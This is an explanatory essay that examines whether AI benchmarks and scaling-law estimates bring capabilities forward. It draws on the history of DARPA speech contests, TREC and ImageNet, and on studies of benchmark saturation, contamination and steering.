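# Do benchmarks and scaling-law estimates speed up the AI capabilities they measure?

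## What would it mean for a measurement to speed up AI?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, regulators have begun to rely on them, and forecasters fit trend lines to them. People build benchmarks to find out how capable AI is, but some researchers who worry about the pace of AI suspect that benchmarks also make it more capable sooner than it would otherwise have been. They suspect the same of published analyses of how performance grows with computing power.

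*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts and illustrates them with MNIST, a collection of small gray images of handwritten digits. The task is to say which digit, from 0 to 9, an image shows. The data are split into a training set, which developers may use as they like, and an evaluation set, which they use only for scoring. The metric is accuracy, the share of digits that a system gets right. The leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Some benchmarks also keep the test problems or answers from developers, as a held-out set. Newer tests look different on the surface. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) describes a shift from grading single answers toward grading agents, models that act in an environment, for instance by repairing a software fault.

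The best methods now read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, so researchers learn little from running it again. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. It then stops working as a target, because everyone has already hit it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then calculating exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated.

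That count depends, though, on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. If the top scores on such a test are 90% and 88%, the index is about 0.8, which is high saturation. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the index is practically zero. The two methods rank benchmarks in nearly the same order, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the "nearly half" figure.

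To estimate a scaling law, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, record each one's error, and fit a curve to the results. The error falls by a predictable amount each time the model, its data and its training compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training) grow by a given factor. A developer can therefore use small, cheap models to estimate how well a large, expensive one will perform.

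### Time brought forward

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given benchmark or publication. Suppose a model first passes a demanding programming test in June 2027, and without the test the same ability would have arrived in September. The test then brought the ability forward by three months.

The figure applies to one capability at one date, and the speed-up may not last. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, guesses that about half of any time gained now by improving language-model agents would be lost later, because early effort uses up easy improvements that later investment would have found anyway. He is sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9 for this fraction. On his central guess, work that brings today's agents forward by a month would bring the agents of some years from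 now forward by only two weeks.

Steering is a change in which capabilities or methods people pursue, whether or not overall progress speeds up. The ARC Prize is a competition built on abstract grid puzzles, and its organizers openly want it to drive progress. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered that year and that paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. The prize may well have drawn some of that attention, but the people behind the extra papers would presumably have worked on something else, which was then delayed or never done. The puzzles may have sped up progress on one kind of reasoning without speeding up AI as a whole.

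Steering research can also speed up or slow down overall progress. A benchmark speeds it up by drawing researchers toward a more productive method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raises the opposite possibility, that the choice of tasks favors some types of model and holds back others that fast progress may need. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarking both prepared the ground for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and narrowed the field to it. So the plentiful evidence that benchmarks influence research doesn't settle whether they have made AI arrive sooner.

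Scores can also rise with little gain in wider ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that for a higher score to count as a capability, it must first hold up on fresh examples of the same kind, then on other tests of the same task, and finally the test must capture what people mean by the task. The first step fails if the model was trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repairs to public software. The top score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. One task could be passed only by a program with a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning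 included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training. This is the developer's own analysis, and it shows that models remembered some tasks but doesn't show how many of those six points came from memory. Scores can also err in the other direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a single benchmark can miss even major differences between models, and combines many benchmarks into one scale for that reason.

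### Four channels

A measurement could help researchers develop a capability sooner by giving them a common target with fast feedback, supplying training material, revealing a better method, or persuading people to invest in the work or join it.

The common target has a long history. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded years of AI research that promised a great deal, and it could not tell whether anyone had made progress. It began to set shared tasks with public training data and to score the results on data that the teams had not seen. The textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021) recounts that researchers who at first objected to being tested twice a year started testing themselves every hour. This is a small example of the feedback channel. A researcher who can score an idea within the hour can quickly drop a bad one, and can build on a rival's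 good one because both teams use the same scale.

Benchmarks contribute more directly when they supply training material. The ARC Prize publishes 400 puzzles for developers to train on. A programming benchmark may also supply a training environment, because its automatic tests can check each repair the model tries, and training can then reinforce the repairs that pass. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI can reliably automate a domain when the training data contains enough relevant knowledge and there is a feedback signal that a computer can verify. An automatically scored benchmark provides that signal, and often some of the data.

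A publication reveals a better method when readers can copy what it describes. Developers may learn from a scaling-law paper how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data, and those who had been dividing it badly can then train a better model for the same money. Competitions also reveal better methods, on a smaller scale. All the winning ARC Prize solutions are open source, so next year's entrants start from them.

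Benchmark results can persuade people who may never run the test themselves. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that technology executives cite their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. Benchmarks can also persuade researchers. In Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues' *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

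Christiano thinks that most of the acceleration from sharing information about capabilities comes through interest and investment. He reasons that recent progress came mainly from scale and general efficiency, and that people who work with language models already have a strong sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. If he is right, a chart that impresses investors could matter more than a test that helps engineers. However, he says little about training material, a channel that works directly through engineers.

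### Why rising scores prove little

The usual evidence that a benchmark sped up AI is that scores rose after it appeared. But scores would often have risen even if the benchmark had no effect.

People tend to build a test when they expect systems to start making progress on it, because a test that every system fails completely is little use for comparing them. A growing field also has more need for tests. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Many of them placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, alongside a major expansion of the field. Some saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once the community had grown too large for everyone to know each other. The number of people publishing in the field's main venues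 rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. On that account, the field's growth led to benchmarks at least as much as the reverse.

Most of the rise in scores on a leaderboard is not an effect of the leaderboard, because other inputs to AI were growing too. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites an estimate that the computation used accounts for 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. The benchmark's own effect isn't simply the other 29%, since that includes data, talent and luck, and the benchmark might have prompted some of the spending on compute.

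The same difficulty affects a more careful result. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, and they read this as consistent with developers repeatedly optimizing against a fixed target, but they say their analysis does not identify the cause. Older benchmarks would also be more saturated if models were improving for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks.

Histories of benchmarks that start from the famous successes leave out cases where a benchmark led to little progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss one such case, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Its organizers supplied data on more than 4,200 families and asked entrants to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, such as school grades. They received 160 entries. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.19 for grades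 and 0.23 for material hardship. A shared target and plenty of effort did not produce accurate predictions, perhaps because the data could not support them. Hardt, who believes that benchmarks did drive machine learning, concedes that their having worked is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

The pace of AI depends on hardware, funding, trained people, commercial demand, the quality of ideas and other factors. When Christiano adds up the effects that worried people attribute to each new paper, product or burst of publicity, the total seems to be far more than 100% of the variation in pace. Most of these effects must therefore be smaller than claimed, and the same is presumably true of most benchmarks.

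### What better evidence would look like

The most helpful evidence would come from comparing two areas of AI that had similar access to compute and talent, but only one of which acquired a good benchmark. If that area then advanced faster, it would be some evidence that the benchmark helped. Such pairs are hard to find, since the area with the benchmark usually had other advantages. A related approach is to check whether another test could have done the same job. For example, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers built a deliberately different substitute for ImageNet and found that it ranked the well-known models identically.

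Surveys can help if their questions state the counterfactual. People are likely to say yes if asked only whether a benchmark was important. To estimate how many months later a result would have come without the benchmark, they have to think about who else was working on the problem and what those researchers would have used instead. Wilson's remark is at least about the counterfactual, although it is one person's view. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed sharply. Some said benchmarks brought people together and moved the field forward, while others said the demand for quick results deprived riskier ideas of funding.

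One can calculate the saving from a better method as its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI reports, compute doubles about every 5.2 months, so a published method that halves the compute needed is worth roughly five months of growth. That is close to the most the first group to use it could gain. If a rival would have found the same method two months later, publication brought the capability forward by at most two months. Groups that were not using the old method gain nothing.

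Developers' own records could show, for example, whether a public test changed what a company trained on, which outsiders can only guess. The independent evaluator METR has had this kind of access for a related question. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. It could also rule out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, which nobody can do from a leaderboard. Even with that access the range is wide, and a single benchmark's effect would be much smaller than a doubling.

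### What hangs on the answer

People who worry about fast AI progress have to decide whether to build such measurements and, if they do, whether to publish them. One poster on the discussion site GreaterWrong asks why anyone counts capability benchmarks as safety work. The poster understands why someone building an AI to do machine-learning research would want a test that reveals where to improve it, but not what a legislator would do with one. The reply is that anyone who wants to restrict AI needs some way to define thresholds, and that many policymakers doubt AI will be a big deal.

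That reply is compatible with a speed-up, since it concerns whether what people learn is worth any time lost. Christiano, who encouraged the creation of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, accepts that information about capabilities can drive faster progress but still favors sharing it. Someone could agree with him about the size of the acceleration but reject his conclusion because they think governments and companies won't act on the test results.

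## Do shared tests speed research up or only redirect it?

Speech-recognition researchers were among the first in AI to organize their work around a shared test, because their funding had run out. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, compared the field's appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson report that his criticism largely ended interest in funding computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt in the early 1970s. When the US government resumed funding, its officials wanted to see what they were getting for the money.

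### The common task framework

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its method to the others. Another program manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987 with two systems. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which words most probably produced a given stretch of sound. The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams competed.

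Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how it worked. The organizers consulted researchers, then published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for scoring it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government agency, wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. The teams received the shared training data and a practice test. At each evaluation, they presented their methods along with their scores.

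Before this, a group could report success on its own recordings by its own measure, and nobody else could tell whether its program was better or its recordings were clearer. Shared data and a shared scorer removed that doubt. Because the winners had to explain their methods, everyone could start the next round from the best method so far. Newcomers also no longer had to collect recordings or invent a measure, which had been a large part of the work of entering the field. Liberman says that taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without any funding. In an abstract for a 2011 meeting of the AAAS, an American scientific society, he suggested that the most important effects may be these lower barriers to entry and faster communication among scientists. If so, much of the benefit came from sharing data and methods, and the ranking may have mattered less.

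The contests of 1987 and 1988 probably led researchers to accept hidden Markov models sooner. The models had existed since the 1960s, but theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Two rounds of testing settled the argument after debate had failed to. But John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that the linguists' low opinion came largely from the weak computers and scarce digital data of earlier decades. Both were improving by 1987. The statistical approach would presumably have won people over in the following years even without DARPA's contests, so the contests deserve credit only for making that happen sooner.

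Shared tests may have helped more by bringing in money than by settling arguments quickly. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that Wayne restarted funding by emphasizing evaluation, and that no other kind of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. This is a participant's judgment, since Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s and lived through the funding drought. If it's right, there would have been much less research without the tests, so they sped it up a lot. But that effect would be specific to a field that nobody trusted, and a new benchmark can't have it in a field that already has plenty of money.

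Liberman adds that in the many areas that later copied the method, error rates typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress came from small improvements, and researchers celebrated a gain of 1%. This steady progress made the programs easy to defend to funders, but we can't tell from it how fast errors would have fallen without the method, and it includes only progress that the chosen measure could detect. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, noted the claim that the DARPA evaluations had significantly raised performance, but also noted that these laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

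### What TREC did for text retrieval

Text retrieval, the matching of documents to a person's query, is the only field in which anyone has tried to quantify the effect. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual competition and workshop. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, had built a large collection of documents with DARPA funding and persuaded the agency to let everyone use it. The first TREC collection held about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use until then held about 12,000. TREC also provided queries and judgments about which documents were relevant to each query, so a team could score its system without hiring anyone to read the results.

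NIST later commissioned the research institute RTI International to study what TREC had achieved. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) compared what happened with a hypothetical history in which nobody created TREC and retrieval research continued without its public funding. They also gave a reason to think research would have been slower without TREC. A company that paid for a large shared collection would have captured only part of the benefit, because its rivals would have gained too, so each company had reason to wait for someone else to do it. According to Rowe and colleagues, no other organization or government agency was actively working on the problem.

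Rowe and colleagues received 404 survey responses, 93 of them from the United States. The sample was small, but the 28 Americans at companies worked for firms that accounted for 58% of US corporate spending on retrieval research in 2008. On average, respondents estimated that people could find what they wanted on the web 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. (Rowe and colleagues explain "215% faster" as taking about half the time, which would fit "2.15 times as fast" better.) From these answers, the researchers calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines over the decade.

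The 32% figure gives a rough estimate of how much time TREC saved. If search improved at a steady rate over those ten years, search engines without TREC's share would have ended the decade with only 68% of the improvement, a level they actually reached after 6.8 years. TREC would then have brought web search forward by about three years, a very large effect for a program that cost less than $2 million in most years.

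There are good reasons to doubt it. Of the 93 Americans, 91 had used TREC's test collections, 77 had attended a workshop and 70 had published papers based on its data. They knew TREC well, but their careers also depended on it. The sample probably missed people who left the field after their ideas did badly under TREC's scoring. The respondents had to guess both how much search had improved and how much of that was due to TREC, and nobody timed any searches. They may also have given too little thought to substitutes, since search companies had strong reasons to build their own test collections and did build them.

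Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had written that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval". In an interview for the study, he said that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the size of those that web companies were using. That period covers most of the decade for which respondents gave TREC 32% of the credit. Some influence could have lasted through people and ideas. A researcher at a search company told the interviewers how useful it was to hire people with hands-on TREC experience. Still, three years looks too high for web search. An effect of that size is easier to believe for academic research in the 1990s, when university groups had no other large collection.

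The study's best-known result is that each dollar spent on TREC returned between $3.35 and $5.07. Rowe and colleagues asked researchers how much TREC's resources were worth to them, a survey technique called contingent valuation, and discounted all sums to 1991 at 7% a year. Benefits were $53.3 million based on the survey answers alone, or $80.7 million when extrapolated to other US organizations, and costs were $15.9 million. The ratios count only savings to researchers, not the hours saved by web users.

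A high benefit-cost ratio doesn't imply a large speed-up. Even the extrapolated benefits, before discounting, come to about $8 million a year for the whole country. TREC could have repaid its cost several times over by saving laboratories from building their own collections, even if it brought better search forward by only a few months.

Rowe and colleagues also cite more direct evidence. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran the systems from successive years on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system, SMART, had improved by 20% to 25% a year on average on one of the main tasks. Because they kept the test the same, easier questions can't explain the gains. But they had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much a similar team without TREC would have improved over those five years.

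### From many methods to one

Koch and Peterson make a much bigger claim than Rowe and colleagues do. They argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field let outside funders set its goals and judge it by narrow measures. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the contests, and worked through archives going back to the 1950s. In their account, AI before benchmarks consisted of rival schools with no agreed way to judge a theory. Some wanted programs that resembled the brain, and others wanted formal logic. Benchmarks let researchers set that dispute aside and count a method as better if it predicted more accurately, whatever the reason.

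Koch and Peterson also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches, and estimated how often new work on each appeared. The number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, just after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The number on the other approaches stayed about the same. Their share shrank because the field was growing quickly, and Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture. But as far as keywords can show, the other approaches did not lose researchers in absolute terms and only failed to attract the newcomers.

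The tests alone probably did not cause this, because AI research relied on benchmarks for about 25 years before the monoculture appeared. During those years decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each in fashion at some point. Koch and Peterson explain that these methods scored about equally well with the data and computers of the time, so researchers could choose among them on other grounds. Reviewers still cared about those grounds. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods could get credit for learning from little data.

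Then graphics chips and very large datasets became available, and neural networks could exploit them far better than other methods. In papers, tables of accuracy scores replaced learning curves. Benchmarks had led researchers to compete on accuracy, but it took cheap computing power for neural networks to win nearly everywhere.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the retitled later version of this history, describes benchmarks and deep learning as influencing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large-scale deep learning excelled. Deep learning models were so hard to understand that reviewers struggled to judge them on anything else and relied more on benchmark scores. This account seems more plausible than one in which benchmarks came first and deep learning followed. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the speed-up benchmarks caused, since some of their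 influence in the 2010s resulted from deep learning's success.

The interviews are most useful for explaining why researchers crowded into one approach. Once they practically needed a top score to publish, the safest plan was to improve the current best system slightly. A principal scientist at Apple, speaking anonymously, told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. That reasoning reflects a company's interests as well as the influence of benchmarks. Google and Facebook owned the data and machines that scaling required, and they would have had commercial reasons to pursue it under almost any system of evaluation.

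Koch and Peterson do think the benchmarks made research faster, because anyone can check a score immediately, while peer review and theory-building are slow. That explanation is plausible and matches what Liberman saw in speech recognition. But they mainly compare AI before and after benchmarks, and computers became vastly more powerful over the same period.

### How much depends on the choice of test

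If tests steer research, a different choice of tests should have favored different methods. *The Benchmark Lottery* checks this with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose scores are averaged into one. The researchers, from Google Brain and DeepMind, re-ranked more than 55 models using different selections of the tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

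They found the same kind of instability in a set of 19 image tasks. They compared the ranking of 32 models on each task with the overall ranking. The average correlation was about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On some tasks, the correlation was negative.

Changing the SuperGLUE tasks produced only six different winners from more than 55 models. The models were already top performers, and most were variants of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The change reordered similar models but did not reveal a neglected alternative that would have won under fairer conditions. A different ranking also doesn't necessarily change what people work on.

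The evidence about GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, comes closer to that. The same researchers looked at every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which gives transformers an advantage because they can relate each word in one piece to each word in the other. The researchers suggest that other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged work on pretrained convolutional networks, a design better known from image recognition. GLUE's wide use may have helped lead nearly everyone to work on transformers, but transformers were also much easier to scale up, and that alone would have been enough reason to choose them.

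Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied dataset use across many such communities in a 2021 paper, which Koch discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers on a task use all the available datasets equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all of them use the same one. They found that work on a given task tended to concentrate on fewer datasets over time. Koch and Peterson add, from the same research, that companies and elite universities produced most of the benchmarks in use across the field.

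Shared tests are partly meant to concentrate research on a few datasets, since results on twenty different ones can't be compared. A high Gini coefficient might mean that a community has agreed on a good measure, or that it is stuck with a poor one. The finding about who makes the benchmarks is more informative. DARPA openly chose its tasks for their military and commercial value. When companies supply the tests, their priorities can become the field's without anyone deciding that they should.

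### Can steering slow progress down?

Shared tests may only redirect research because the supply of researchers is limited. When a type of model becomes popular, more people tune it, so it scores higher and becomes more popular still. *The Benchmark Lottery* asks how much progress the same time, talent and computing power would have brought if people had spent them on a different type of model. A new idea also has to compete with all the tricks that earlier researchers have found for the benchmark. It may lose at first, and so never get the tuning that would have let it win. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that the chase for top scores crowds out more promising opportunities, including interdisciplinary work. They also warn that claims of superhuman performance could raise expectations that AI then fails to meet, leading to another collapse in funding. Such a collapse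 might cancel out any earlier gain in speed.

All of this is possible, but nobody can point to the method the field should have pursued, partly because any test is limited in what it can show. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht observes that the field advances only by demonstrating that methods work. A paper claiming that something can't be done carries little weight, because a high-school student may change the rules slightly and do it. By the same logic, poor early scores are weak evidence that a neglected method would have failed with more effort.

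Benchmarks can help unfashionable methods as well as popular ones. In the early 2000s, neural networks were out of favor, and support vector machines had better theory behind them. The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had nearly the same design as one from 1989 but was much larger. Reviewers who valued theory had little reason to welcome it, but they could not dispute its score. Recht even says that the contest is why people use neural networks today instead of other methods. The benchmark helped neural networks only once the chips and data were available.

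Whether steering slows progress also depends on the time period. If many people work on the approach that is currently best, capabilities improve quickly in the short run, but progress suffers later if that approach stalls and nobody has developed an alternative. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, told Koch and Peterson that the field would have to explore new directions when scaling stalled, and he believed that returns had already been diminishing for years. Since that interview, models have kept improving quickly. So far, the concentration on deep learning seems much more likely to have sped up progress than delayed it, though it may have made models harder to explain and increased electricity use.

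### Why competitive testing worked better than theory predicted

Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including the charge that they give large companies a structural advantage. But he replies in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Elsewhere he calls the governing principle the iron rule of machine learning, a phrase adapted from the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of science. *Position* (2025) summarizes the rule as accepting any approach that improves the benchmark result. Under this rule, researchers don't need a theory, a credential or their colleagues' approval.

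Statistical theory gives a clear reason to expect that reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable. A test set is trustworthy if developers use it once, but in practice they see the score, adjust the model and try again, and they also read about everyone else's scores. Suppose a test has N questions and a developer has seen the scores of i earlier attempts. The developer can then gain an advantage of roughly √(i/N) without learning anything about the task. One way is to submit many random answer sheets, keep those that happen to beat chance, and combine them by majority vote. With 10,000 questions and 100 attempts, the square root is 0.1, or about ten percentage points. With 10,000 attempts it reaches 1, and a high score need not reflect any ability at the task.

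CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, has 10,000 test images. Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers have used it, and most of them must have involved many attempts. The ranking of well-known models on CIFAR-10 still largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, even though, in theory, so much reuse could have made the leaderboard worthless. When researchers collected fresh test images for both, the models' accuracy changed but their order held up. Developers evidently don't behave like the cheater in the proof. *The Benchmark Lottery* cites a study of competitions on the website Kaggle that found no significant overfitting, and other work showing that overfitting is much harder when a test has many possible answers.

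This is good evidence against the claim that benchmarks misled researchers into adopting worse methods. It also weakens the lottery argument for image recognition, since the models ranked in the same order even on the substitute for ImageNet that was deliberately made different. But it doesn't address the complaint that alternative methods were neglected, because a stable ranking compares only the models that people built.

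However, *Position* points out that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. Some of the image models in *The Benchmark Lottery* had learned from different datasets, and its tasks were far more varied, which may help explain why its results differ so much from Hardt's. Language models now train on huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect, so a weaker model may win because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Hardt also notes that on popular benchmarks that average many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

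The tests have also lost much of the independence that NIST gave them. In the speech contests, NIST wrote the scoring software and everyone took the same test. Today, companies that release language models choose which results to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks they highlight are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science, engineering and especially mathematics. The paper argues that these benchmarks serve a company's market position more than scientific evaluation. A company can still use such a test to improve its models, but its rivals learn less from the result than BBN's rivals did in 1987, because the score no longer comes with an explanation of the winning method.

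## What did ImageNet contribute to deep learning?

ImageNet is the usual example of a benchmark that sped up AI. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced this collection of labeled photographs in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. They then searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to confirm what the pictures showed. Several workers voted on each image, and more votes were needed to label a picture "Burmese cat" than to label it "cat". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

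The yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. In 2012 the teams received 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 more for checking their progress. They were scored on another 100,000 images, whose labels the organizers kept secret. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five guesses. Each photograph had only one label but might show several things. If a picture showed a strawberry and an apple, a program could guess both and be counted right whichever one was the label.

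Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning error rates up to 2014 for teams that trained only on the supplied images. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later rates and the number of entries each year.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 | Hand-designed features |
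| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 | Deep neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 | Deep neural network |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 | Deep neural network |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 | Deep neural network |

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5%, which the winning program first beat in 2015.

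Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto produced the big drop in 2012 with the network that people now call AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, which learns small filters and applies each of them across the whole picture. The next four teams used hand-designed features and had errors of 26.2%, 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points was far too large to be luck, since the organizers' 99.9% confidence intervals extended less than half a point either way. (Krizhevsky's team also reported an error of 15.3%, but for that entry it trained on extra pictures from the full ImageNet collection.)

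The older methods, which relied on hand-designed features, had almost stopped improving. The winning error fell by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and the runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, perhaps because the organizers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog. Even at 2.4 points a year, the older methods would have needed about four more years to reach AlexNet's score. Those four years are an estimate of how far ahead neural networks were, not of how much time ImageNet saved, because neural networks would have existed without it.

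ImageNet provided a training set large enough for big networks, a common test, and a public contest that convinced skeptics. Some of these would have been much easier to replace than others.

### The training set

AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, and a network that large can memorize a small set of pictures without learning what the categories have in common. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) explain that even ImageNet was not really big enough for a network of this size. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labeled images supply about 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters. They therefore trained on shifted and mirrored crops of each picture, which gave them 2,048 times as many (very similar) examples, and used dropout, which switches off randomly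 chosen parts of the network during training. Without the crops, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

Earlier collections of carefully labeled photographs were far smaller than ImageNet. PASCAL VOC, the closest predecessor of the ImageNet contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, and ImageNet's contest that year had 74 times as many images. A network of AlexNet's size would very probably have failed if trained only on PASCAL VOC. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called the large labeled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

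The contest's results also suggest roughly how much data mattered compared with better methods. In 2013 the organizers added a harder task, object detection, which requires a program to find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around it. The University of Amsterdam's program scored 22.6% on the standard measure that year. The same program scored 26.3% with the larger training set of 2014. The team's improved 2014 program scored 32.0% on that set, and 35.4% when the team added images from the main contest. Extra data therefore account for 7.1 points of the 12.8-point gain, and better methods for 5.7. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the year's overall rise in detection scores to better algorithms and say that it was not just a matter of data, but data contributed slightly more for this team, the only one with figures for every step.

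Other groups could have built a similar collection, because they had access to the web photographs, search engines and cheap online labor that ImageNet required. TinyImages, from 2008, already had 80 million pictures, though they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels. Two large collections of photographs, Places and COCO, followed in 2014. Careful labeling may not have been essential either. Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that the well-known models ranked in the same order on a substitute dataset of noisy images from a web crawl, which matched ImageNet only in size.

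However, the makers of Places and COCO had ImageNet's example to follow. COCO was also much smaller than the contest's dataset, with about 328,000 images in 91 categories. It seems reasonable to think that without ImageNet, a usable replacement would have appeared in 2014 or 2015, or possibly later if nobody had yet seen a large network succeed on photographs.

### The common test

The common test was the easiest contribution to replace. PASCAL VOC had held a yearly contest since 2005, and Russakovsky and colleagues say that it inspired many of ImageNet's design choices. The first ImageNet contest took place as part of PASCAL's. The exact scoring rule hardly mattered, because the organizers tried three measures of error and all of them ranked the teams in the same order. One of these measures treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship.

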